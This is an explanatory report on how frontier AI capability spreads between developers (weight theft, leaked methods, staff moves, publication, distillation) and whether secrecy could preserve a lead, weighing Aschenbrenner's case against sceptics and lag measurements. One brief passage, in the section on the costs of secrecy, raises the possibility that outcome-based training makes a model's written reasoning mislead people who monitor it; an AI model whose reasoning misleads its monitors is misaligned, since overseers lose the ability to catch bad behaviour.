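# Which routes of AI diffusion secrecy could close, and which it could not

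## How AI capability spreads, and what it means to close a route

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and other developers tend to reach the same level of capability some months later. This delay is called the lag. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, compared the best freely downloadable models with the best models that companies keep on their own servers. It put the lag between them at four months on average in the first part of 2026, using an index that combines many tests.

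Developers behind the leader catch up partly through their own research and partly by acquiring what the leader has already worked out. A diffusion channel is a route by which one developer gains a capability that another already has. The effect secrecy could have on a channel depends on what travels along it, which may be a file, an idea, a person's skill or just the news that something works.

### What goes into a model and what comes out

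Building a modern AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Ben Buchanan called these inputs the "AI triad" in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University.

Computing power, or compute, is the expensive input. It is the work that chips do to train, test or run a model, counted in arithmetic operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training data are text, images, code and other examples, mostly from the internet, which developers clean and filter before use.

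The third input, methods, matters most for secrecy. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that improves AI systems, and it is an algorithmic secret for as long as its holder keeps it private. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, sorted insights by the stage at which they apply. Some concern the design of the model, the choice of data or the first round of training. Others refine a model that has already been through that round, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. The rest make a finished model cheaper to run or better at using its time. An insight can be a trick that takes two sentences to explain, or a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. Together they add up: between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the compute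 that a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. (The factor by which a method cuts the compute bill is its compute-equivalent gain.)

Training turns these inputs into weights. A model is a network of simple processing units, and a number sets the strength of each connection between them. Whenever the model makes a mistake in training, the training program adjusts those numbers slightly. The weights are the resulting numbers, stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, describes obtaining the file as functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself, without the cost of training.

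A thief who steals weights therefore gets one working model immediately, while one who steals an insight gets no model but can apply the insight to every model they train from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrated this with training on human feedback, which did much to make chatbots usable. A rival who had learned the technique before its inventors published it would have had no new model to use that day, but would have had an advantage in each later generation of models.

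### The channels

Capability can pass from one developer to another in five main ways.

- Someone steals the weights, by hacking or with an insider's help, and runs the model on other machines.
- A method leaks, because a spy copies a document or an engineer talks too freely at a party.
- A researcher takes a job with a rival and brings along what they know, including tacit knowledge, the kind of skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.
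- A developer publishes a paper describing a method, or releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, and rivals help themselves.
- A company puts a product on sale, which proves to everyone that the thing can be done and lets rivals collect the model's answers. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is distillation.

AI capabilities shift between these channels as developers change their practices. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) listed open release, reproduction by other developers and theft as ways for dangerous capabilities to proliferate. By then, leading companies had stopped publishing even basic facts about their models, such as the design and the compute used. As a result, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), gains in efficiency spread mainly through employees switching companies.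 The end of publication had slowed the spread of these gains without stopping it, so a judgement about closing any one channel has to allow for capabilities spreading through the others.

Copying can also take a developer only so far. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) distinguished inventing better methods from replicating a rival's methods and training on a rival's outputs. It concluded that only invention gives a developer with little compute a chance of overtaking the leader, while the other two mainly help it catch up. Catching up may still matter a good deal, since a developer close behind needs only one good idea of its own to get in front.

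### What the receiver must already have

The value of a leaked item depends on what its receiver can do with it. Weights require the least, because the receiver needs chips to run the model but no research programme. A training recipe requires much more. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues pointed out, it has value only for someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. A receiver without them could still sell the recipe to someone better equipped, or use part of it to fix a particular weakness.

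The shortfall can be large. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic, a leading American developer, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even if a follower in that position learned every method behind a new model on the day of its release, it would still have to train its own model, which might take three months, while the leader kept advancing. In practice, followers learn less than that. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they have a lot to work out beyond what they learn from outside.

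So the same leak can be disastrous or minor, depending on who receives it. A secrecy policy aimed at a well-funded state with its own data centres has to be far stricter than one aimed at a small company.

### Two kinds of secrecy

A company can keep its own secrets by choosing what to publish, limiting which employees see what, and having them sign nondisclosure agreements. This is ordinary commercial confidentiality, and the company can relax it whenever it likes. Breaking it usually leads to dismissal or a lawsuit.

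When a government classifies information, it legally designates the information as secret, penalizes disclosure, and allows access only to people it has cleared. The United States grades classified information by the harm its release could do. *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), explains that "secret" covers information whose release could cause "serious" damage to national security, and "top secret" covers information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave" damage. Some information stays classified for a short while and some for 50 or 75 years, while the design details of weapons of mass destruction stay classified indefinitely.

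Both kinds of secrecy rely on compartmentalisation, which means dividing secret work so that each person knows only the part they need. In a company, this may just be a habit of not telling other teams about sensitive research. In its strictest form, nobody who works in one top compartment may enter another. This restriction makes AI research harder because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas.

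### Four questions for every channel

The channels differ in ways that matter to anyone trying to block them, and four questions bring the differences out.

1. Does the channel run through something the holder controls? A channel is closable if the holder, or its government, can block it by its own decision, without the cooperation of rivals. A company controls its own servers, and it decides whether to release a model. It has no say over what a rival's scientists think of next. Control can also run out. Once a developer has published a model's weights it can neither withdraw access nor monitor what people do with the model, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out, so that channel is closable only beforehand.

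2. How many people must know the secret? Every additional employee who works with an insight raises the risk of a leak. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers and off everyone's laptop, whereas a training technique has to reach the engineers who apply it. Nor are the most valuable ideas necessarily the bulkiest. Experts at a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in 2025 observed that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most current models, could escape through an overheard phone call.

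3. Can a rival get there without any leak? Independent rediscovery happens when a second group finds the same result with no information from the first. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography, the basis of much internet security, and kept it private, only for the method to appear in the open literature years later. Pruet and colleagues used the case to separate secrets about the physical world or about mathematics, which anyone clever enough can find, from secrets about people, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans. AI methods belong with the cryptography. Their shelf life varies enormously: Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reckoned that some innovations give an advantage for weeks and others for years.

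4. What does closing the channel cost the holder? The RAND study described five levels of protection for insights, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker. The lowest two are good security practice and hardly disturb anyone's work. At the third, staff begin to notice the constraints. Holding off the routine operations of leading state intelligence services, the fourth level, would mean shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel, reviews of social media posts and remote work only from approved locations. Against a top-priority operation by the most capable states, the list grows to include government-style clearances, no remote work on protected insights at all, and living quarters on site. Parts of this would take years to set up and might need government help. The experts whom RAND consulted disagreed about whether it was worth it, though not about the facts: those who wanted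 strong security accepted that it would be costly, and those who stressed the costs did not generally deny the need.

An attempt to close a route can go well in one respect and badly in another. A company can decline to publish a method without spending much on security staff or buildings, but a rival may find the method anyway. If the company also confines the method to a dozen people, its other researchers may work more slowly because they can't use it.

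### Stopping a channel and delaying it

Stopping a route means that a capability never spreads along it, while delaying a route means that the capability arrives later than it otherwise would. Delay is the more realistic aim for most of the routes above, because reproducing a capability gets easier over time even when nothing leaks. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, modelled how the cost of reproducing a capability falls after a developer has demonstrated it, as hardware improves, methods get more efficient, and knowledge spreads. The number of people who would want the capability and could afford it grows every year, even if the rules stay the same.

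Keeping methods private slows this process without ending it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with modest budgets gain on the frontier, allows that leading companies may withhold their best innovations. Catching up could then take much longer, but it would still happen eventually as long as the whole field continued to share some progress.

How much time does a given lead buy? Less obvious than it looks, since the lag is not the same as the time a follower needs to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, wrote the follower's progress as a sum of two parts:

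follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part is diffusion, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month. In Gan's example δ is about 0.106. If the leader stood still and the follower did no research, diffusion would halve the gap about every six and a half months. There is less to copy as the follower draws near, so the last stretch depends on its own research. This is why a follower six months behind can need 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Gan took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards from them to find that diffusion would supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start. These figures don't measure any real company or country, but the direction of the effect is still informative.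 In the model, cutting diffusion lengthens the time that the follower needs to catch up.

A secrecy policy may only need to cause a delay, because a secret has to last only as long as its holder can use the time. Sytsma argued that governments should use the delay to build safeguards and defences, and in particular to control the other things a person would need to cause harm with an AI capability, because those things may stay scarce after the models have become common. A few months might be enough to repair a known flaw in widely used software but useless for a project that takes a decade. The length of the delay also depends on the follower's resources. When Gan gave the follower the same compute as the leader and left it six months behind, it caught up with the halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12.

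## The case that secrecy could preserve a large lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. He thought companies might build AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also thought the United States could stay years ahead of China if its AI companies kept their methods secret, but that they were on course to give those methods away. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of his forecasts, he has said that OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 after he sent its board a memo about security.

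### Methods against chips

Aschenbrenner wanted to protect both model weights and algorithmic secrets, but he thought the secrets needed protecting sooner. Companies were already working out in 2024 the methods they would use to build AGI. He argued that a stolen copy of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, would have done little for China without the methods behind it. Weights would become critical once a model could do AI research by itself, since a thief could then use copies of it to do that research and catch up from far behind.

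He reckoned that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of about 3.2. (A halving every eight months, the historical rate for language models, works out at 2.8.) Gains like these compound:

leader's advantage after n years = 10^(n/2)

If a company's methods improve by half an order of magnitude a year, they become 10 times more efficient in their use of compute after two years and 100 times after four. A company that kept every new method secret for four years, while its rival found none, could match the rival's model with a hundredth of the compute. Aschenbrenner's claim that American secrets could be worth a cluster of chips 10 to 100 times larger is based on this kind of calculation. He expected a further gain from "unhobbling", his word for techniques that make an existing model more useful. But if the rival improves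 its own methods at half the leader's rate, measured in orders of magnitude, the leader's advantage after four years is 10-fold instead of 100-fold.

American policy at the time concentrated on chips. Aschenbrenner estimated that export controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese developers perhaps threefold, which one year of leaked methods would about offset. He also doubted that the controls would hold China back for long. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later chapter, he put Huawei's Ascend 910B chip only two to three times behind an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance per dollar. China had also added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. If China could outbuild America, the American lead would depend on methods, and theft could eliminate it.

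Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that methods are valuable but ranked the priorities differently. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, he said that some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code, and that the people trying to steal them "may be succeeding". He wanted the government's help against them. But he called export controls on chips the most important policy for American national security, because with the same methods, a developer with more chips gets a better model.

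The two positions are closer than they look. If methods multiply the effect of compute, a tenfold loss of either does equal harm, and the priority should go to whichever a rival would find harder to replace. Aschenbrenner thought China had a reasonable chance of making enough chips within a few years. Amodei put Huawei about four years behind Nvidia and guessed the gap would take ten or twenty years to close.

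Aschenbrenner also expected developers to run short of internet text to train on. Beyond this "data wall", more compute would not make a better model, so a rival who lacked the technique for getting past it could not catch up by buying more compute. He expected the technique to come from work on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, or on synthetic data, which models write themselves.

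He was right about the direction. Later in 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and Amodei credited such models with reducing the need for data. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* rates as comparable to o1 at reasoning. So the best candidate for an essential breakthrough kept OpenAI ahead for only a few months.

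### Why the leaders should have pulled away

Until about 2022, anyone could read how to build a good language model. The basic idea was to train a very large transformer on internet text, and published papers described many of the refinements, such as how to balance a model's size against the amount of data. Many companies therefore had decent models, and their ranking depended mostly on money and chips. Then the leading companies stopped publishing, and hardly any frontier progress came from universities any more, so Aschenbrenner expected gaps to open between companies, between countries, and between private and open models.

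By mid-2026 those gaps had not opened. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, as matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks without supervision. *Red Lines* (2026), an assessment of the security risks from Chinese AI, reports that at least seven Chinese developers make formidable systems and release the weights. In a forum post written partly with AI, Edison (2026) graded Aschenbrenner's forecasts and judged his prediction that open models would fade to be the clearest miss.

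Aschenbrenner's missed prediction is less damaging to the case for secrecy than it seems, because he said American companies would pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked at once. He would therefore expect a narrow gap if the companies had poor security. A sceptic who thinks competent rivals can find the methods for themselves would also expect a narrow gap. Amodei worried about theft, but he still described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as the American leaders. The size of the gap can't settle which explanation is right. If American companies tightened their security, Aschenbrenner would expect the gap to widen a great deal, while the sceptic would expect it to hardly change.

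### Dozens of people

Aschenbrenner estimated that in 2024 thousands of people across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He thought very few of them needed that access. Many employees may have to know the general idea behind a breakthrough, but perhaps only dozens at each company must know how to make it work. The company could vet those people, separate them from other teams and monitor them closely.

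Some simple probability shows how much this would help. If each person with access has a chance p of working for a foreign service, then among n people

chance of at least one spy = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) assumed that foreign intelligence services had compromised about 0.5% of the staff with privileged access at the leading American company, roughly the rate among the thousand most important employees of the Manhattan Project. He projected that this share would rise to 1% in 2026. At 1%, a group of 1,000 almost certainly contains a spy, while the probability is 87% for a group of 200 and about 40% for a group of 50. Small groups also limit the damage, since a spy in one of them learns about one breakthrough rather than the whole programme.

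Restricting access helps a lot, but it leaves a considerable risk even when only 50 people have it. Dean was more pessimistic than Aschenbrenner about how soon companies would restrict access. He expected about 2,000 people at the leading company to have broad access through 2026. The number would fall to about 200 in 2027 and then to 100, largely because AI would be doing enough of the research for the company to shut out most of its staff. Aschenbrenner proposed restricting access while people still did the research.

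Dean also judged methods much harder to guard than weights. In his forecast, a thief who wants the weights must move about two terabytes of data, while one who wants the best ideas of the past month needs only a kilobyte, which an employee could carry out by memory. (He called this a millionfold difference, though his own figures make it about two billion.)

Aschenbrenner argued that companies can keep a secret that takes only an hour to tell, because quantitative trading firms already do. These firms, such as Jane Street, trade on statistical patterns that their competitors have not found. Several people had told him that they could reduce their firm's advantage to about zero by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet the firms keep their advantage.

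The example shows that short secrets don't always get out, but it is a weaker guide to AI. Aschenbrenner was relying on what acquaintances had told him, and a firm whose secret did escape would no longer be around to count as an example. Trading firms don't sell the public a product that rivals can study. They also worry mainly about other firms, whereas an AI company may have to deal with a foreign intelligence service. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this last difference. He thought that copying the habits of secretive financial firms would put AI companies in a much better position against ordinary industrial espionage, but that defending against a determined state would require far more.

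### Ninety per cent speed

Tight security slows research, and some people in the industry thought this alone made it not worthwhile. Aschenbrenner replied that American companies would do better to advance at 90% of full speed and keep the results than to advance at full speed and have everything stolen.

Whether this is true depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from theft. Suppose that without tight security the leader makes one year's worth of progress each year, and that with it the leader makes 0.9. The follower moves at a pace s when it can steal methods and at a slower pace r when it can't. Then

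lead gained per year without security = 1 − s

lead gained per year with security = 0.9 − r

Suppose security slows the leader by 10%, and let s and r be the follower's pace with and without theft, as fractions of the leader's normal pace. Security then helps the leader if s − r is greater than 0.1. In Aschenbrenner's extreme case, the follower steals everything and s is 1. The leader then gains no ground without security, but with it gains ground on any follower whose own pace is below 0.9. If the follower learns mostly from published papers and its own experiments, r is nearly as large as s, and security mainly slows the leader down. Aschenbrenner offered the 10% as an illustration, not a measurement.

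He argued that companies had not already made this trade because a company that slows itself by 10% may lose ground to its American competitors, while the whole country gets the benefit of keeping China out. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons, and the usual remedy is to make everyone share the burden. He added that the government would eventually impose strict security, and that companies would lose less time by building it up in stages than by adopting it all at once.

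Others accepted that secrets would leak but thought American companies could stay slightly ahead by working faster. Aschenbrenner thought a slight lead was not enough. He argued that a leader who was one or two years ahead could spend six extra months making sure that a very powerful system behaved as intended, while one who was only one or two months ahead would have to rush. RAND also warned that leaks could erase advantages that had taken years and billions of dollars to build.

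### What only a government could do

Aschenbrenner did not believe that a private company could withstand a foreign state's top-priority operation. Russian hackers had recently stolen emails from Microsoft's executives, and Microsoft has far more experience of such attacks than a young AI company. A security expert told him that even after a crash programme by the companies, China would probably still be able to steal the weights of an AGI if it made this its first priority. The expert said that bringing the probability below 10% would take something close to a government project.

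A government can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the expertise of its intelligence agencies. Aschenbrenner's list of measures included cutting data centres off from outside networks and guarding them as heavily as a military base, whether they train models or run them. Researchers would work under constant monitoring in secure government-style facilities, and anyone running code would need approval from several people. In another chapter, *The Project*, he predicted that some form of government AGI programme would be under way by 2027 or 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site.

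As of August 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* recorded no merger of the leading companies and no vast appropriation from Congress, although Aschenbrenner's deadline had not yet passed. Screening staff would be a large practical obstacle. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked the background of each one, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* An AI project would need stricter screening, and even a standard government check can take months or years. Screening a few hundred researchers would be easier than screening 129,000 people, but it would still take too long to stop a leak that Aschenbrenner expected within two years.

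Jeremie and Edouard Harris share his fears, but in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) they argued that the United States must fix the security of its AI companies whether or not it launches a national project. According to *Securing Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, they visited data centres with intelligence officials and special operators. They gave much attention to American data centres' dependence on Chinese factories for key components, many of which an adversary could tamper with. Vetting can't fix this weakness. Dean expected the government to step in, but only after China had stolen a leading model's weights in early 2027. He forecast that methods would not be safe from the most capable states until 2028.

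Aschenbrenner found one reason for hope, which was that China's government had probably not grasped the importance of AGI and so was not yet spying as hard as it could. American security only had to stay ahead of China's actual effort. But secrecy can increase that effort. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US government commission on China, observed that outsiders could not try Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do.

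### The forecast of a leak within two years

Aschenbrenner warned that within 12 to 24 months, American companies would develop the key breakthroughs for AGI and promptly leak them to the Chinese Communist Party. The 24 months ended in June 2026.

Chinese developers did stay close, as forecast. Mahmood (2026) called China a "fast-following adversary" in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, and told a House committee the same month that the usual estimate of its lag was about seven months. It is harder to tell whether the methods that kept them close were "key AGI breakthroughs", because there is no agreed list of what AGI requires. Training models to reason is the strongest candidate.

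The claim that the methods leaked is the hardest to check. Mahmood alleged a state-backed campaign that combines direct theft with distillation, and the Harrises judged it likely that foreign powers had already penetrated the American companies. They were arguing for a tougher response to China, and the presence of spies inside a company would not show which methods they took. Aschenbrenner's example, the theft of AI code from Google, dates from 2022 and 2023, so it can't count towards a forecast made in 2024.

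*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* concludes more firmly that Aschenbrenner was right about diffusion but wrong about the channel, because Chinese companies caught up through papers and reverse engineering. That conclusion also goes beyond the public evidence, since successful spies leave little trace and a company that has stolen a method has good reason to credit a paper. By mid-2026, a rival was close behind, largely as Aschenbrenner had feared, but the cause he gave remained unproved. China's closeness alone doesn't show that his forecast was correct, because the dispute is over how China got close.

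### Fermi's graphite

Aschenbrenner cited the atomic bomb as proof that secrecy can decide a technological race. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues in America to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, in case it helped Nazi Germany. Most resisted. Niels Bohr, the most eminent of them, insisted that secrecy must never enter physics.

The dispute was sharpest over graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. A good moderator absorbs few neutrons. In the autumn of 1940 Enrico Fermi finished measurements which suggested that graphite would work. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep them secret, but eventually agreed. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe made the same kind of measurement in Heidelberg and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans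 had no American figure to compare with his, so they chose heavy water. Aschenbrenner says this choice doomed their project.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (Park et al., 2024) re-examined wartime American and German reports and concluded that giving up graphite was a reasonable response to the graphite Germany had. In the usual account, Bothe mistakenly left air gaps between his graphite bricks and did not realise that the graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The paper found that the Americans and the Germans both used wrong values for how carbon absorbs and scatters neutrons, as a summary from the physics journal EPJ D explains. But the Americans could make very pure graphite from petroleum coke, while German manufacturers started from coal and ended up with more boron.

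If they are right, Fermi's silence mattered less than Aschenbrenner believed, though it may still have mattered somewhat. The Germans would have learned from a published American result that some graphite was good enough, and might have looked for a purer supply. It is unclear whether they could have obtained it in wartime.

It is also unclear whether the choice of moderator decided the project's outcome. The historian Mark Walker, who studied the project's declassified reports, concluded that a new weapon had little priority while Germany seemed to be winning, and that from early 1942 the army had to concentrate on the short term. Others think the scientists themselves shied away from making progress.

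Even in Aschenbrenner's account, this secret was unusual. It was a single measured number that only a few people knew, and it was easy to keep because Fermi only had to leave a paper unpublished. The Germans also had a wrong answer of their own, and without the paper they had no reason to doubt it.

An AI company has hundreds of methods to protect, adds more every month and employs many people who use them. Its rivals can usually tell they are missing something because they can see what its models do. The closest equivalent to Fermi's number would be knowing that a technique that fails in small experiments works in very large ones. A rival that had tried the technique only in small experiments and dropped it might not return to it for years, unless someone published the result or released a model that revealed it.

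## The case that secrecy would buy only months

A sceptical reply to Aschenbrenner is that even strict secrecy would delay a competent rival by months, not years. On this view, the leading companies are ahead mostly because they have more chips, and rivals already know most of the methods or could soon work them out. Much of the support comes from work on other questions, such as whether poorer developers can compete or what employees of AI companies know that outsiders don't. A separate complaint is that secrecy makes things harder for the company that practises it and for outsiders who want to check that its models are safe.

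### A tenth of the chips

In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI considered how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up with them. It asked whether inventing methods, copying them or training on a rival's outputs would help the developer with less compute much more than it would help the leaders. A method that makes both twice as efficient leaves the tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

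A shortage of compute may encourage invention. DeepSeek devised a leaner version of the attention mechanism and a simpler form of reinforcement learning, and a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But testing ideas also takes compute, and experiments account for most of what AI companies spend on it. Some methods save more as a developer uses more compute, so they favour the companies that have the most. Richer companies also pay better: a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI pointed out that the biggest recent advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, and saw no reason to expect poorer companies to out-invent them.

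Copying can be quick. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the broad outline of its design. Within seven months a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Epoch AI still doubted that copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. The leaders also learn from others, by reading academic papers, studying open models and hiring people from poorer companies. Training on a rival's outputs looked more promising, but Epoch AI guessed that it would make the gap several times smaller without closing it.

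So a leader with ten times the compute would probably stay ahead even if its methods leaked, which counts against Aschenbrenner's fear that theft could wipe out the American lead. But if other companies' outputs make up for a good part of a tenfold compute shortage, losing them would set the follower back, and Epoch AI accepted that the leaders could keep their strongest models to themselves or to chosen customers.

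Epoch AI tentatively attributed the steady lead of American models over Chinese ones to a steady gap in compute. It thought the gap might widen over the next two or three years, as American companies build enormous data centres while export controls and a weaker chip industry hold China back. Leading companies can also run more copies of the best AI to speed up their own research. On this account, the American lead could grow without any new secrecy.

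### Two and a half months of foresight

Another reason for doubt is that the leading companies may have little left to hide. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered the value of their private information in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026). He compared the access an employee normally gets at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic with a crystal ball that would tell him now everything he would know in n months. He estimated that the two would be equally useful if n were 2.5, close to the median view of the company employees he had asked.

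He arrived at the number by judgement, after going through three kinds of inside knowledge.

- **Safety work.** Employees know much more than outsiders about how companies train models to behave well. Shlegeris thought this was their most important advantage.
- **New models.** Employees sometimes see these early. OpenAI finished the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, though competition now pushes companies to release models sooner.
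- **Methods.** He ranked these last. He doubted that the companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind despite having less compute and worse data.

An employee also sees only one company's secrets, and not all of those.

Shlegeris was judging information by how much it would help him make AI go well, and a rival would judge it differently. In his view, none of the publicly known changes to model design since GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model of this type, matters for understanding whether an AI will pursue the goals its developers intended. A rival might still have paid a lot to learn some of them early. Shlegeris is also an unusually well-informed outsider. He talks to company researchers all the time, hears the rumours, and is occasionally told things that sound like important commercial secrets. The 2.5-month figure therefore depends partly on how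 much the companies leak. If they stopped the gossip, as Aschenbrenner wanted, a job inside one would be worth more than that.

Some secrets did matter, even by his standard. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the best way to balance a model's size against its training data before Google DeepMind published it. But this example also supports the doubters' case, because three competitors had the same secret at once, whether they each found it or heard it from one another.

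Shlegeris expected the insiders' advantage to shrink for a while and then perhaps grow a lot. If one company's AI sped up its research so much that it got well ahead of its competitors, the company would be under less pressure to release its best models, and the gossip might stop. It would also make far more progress in two months than it does now. Aschenbrenner's plan is meant for this situation, so an estimate based on conditions in early 2026 is a poor guide to what secrecy would be worth then.

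### What secrecy costs

Secrecy has drawbacks beyond the slowdown that Aschenbrenner accepted in exchange for tight security. A commenter on Shlegeris's post suggested that employees who are sure they hold the secret to some capability may disregard outside research on it. The leaders also benefit from other people's openness, which they would lose if everyone copied their secrecy. Holding back products is also expensive. Shlegeris thought that OpenAI, whose lead has shrunk since ChatGPT, could probably no longer afford to hold back a leading model for seven months.

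Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the opposite case in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. As Epoch AI summarises it, he argued that open models give users more privacy, become safer because many people examine them, and improve because outsiders work on them. Meta has since become less open. Epoch AI's data list Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through the company's own service, although Meta reportedly plans to open versions of its new models eventually. The Chinese company Baidu switched to open release with ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek's success with the same approach as a reason. These reversals suggest that companies choose openness when it suits their market position, though they don't refute Zuckerberg's arguments.

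The argument about safety doesn't depend on any company's commercial interests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, pointed out in its July 2026 *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to model weights. Shlegeris gave examples of what outsiders can't find out. Little is public about how the leading companies carry out "character training", which shapes a model's personality and values. He would also like to know whether rewarding a model for its final answers changes the reasoning it writes out beforehand. If it does, people who read that reasoning to catch bad behaviour may be misled. He worried that in a period of very fast progress, the public might hear about important decisions only after they had become irreversible.

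A company could keep its efficient training methods private and still disclose how it makes its models safe. Another commenter on Shlegeris's post wondered why companies guard safety techniques, since these seem less commercially sensitive. Governments can also inspect models that the public can't. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, ran three American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A California law, SB-53, requires companies to report every three months on risks from the models they use internally.

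The two kinds of information are hard to separate completely, because Shlegeris particularly wants to know how companies combine safety training with the training that makes models more capable. But secrecy shuts out safety researchers mainly when companies or governments apply it to everything.

### How far behind the followers are

Measuring a lag in months means finding the date at which the leaders were as good as the follower is now. CAISI does this with a technique from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability a for each model and a difficulty d for each task:

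chance that a model solves a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) found that the open-weight model, tested in April 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. The evaluation estimated ability by fitting a formula to results from 35 models on 16 sets of tests, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Under this formula, a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

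An eight-month lag is a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 were close on well-known tests, scoring 97% and 100% in one public mathematics competition, but they scored 44% and 78% on a software test that CAISI had built and kept private. Developers can choose which results to publish, and a model may have seen public test questions in training, so the discrepancy is a good argument for outside testing.

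| Comparison | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models, average from 2023 to late 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months (from 4 to 14) |
| Open behind closed models, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | CAISI, May 2026 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, all subjects | CAISI, July 2026 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, hacking | CAISI, July 2026 | about 4 months |
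| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Measurements disagree on whether open models are catching up. AISI's tests showed them catching up in hacking, where they had lagged by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of their general lag rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to a little more in 2026.

The estimated lag also depends on how a gap in scores is converted into months. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag in 2026 corresponded to a gap of eight points on its index. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that the best score on that index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, eight points represent nearly seven months of progress. Raw scores are even harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford University finding that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart,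 but that figure does not show how long closing the gap would take.

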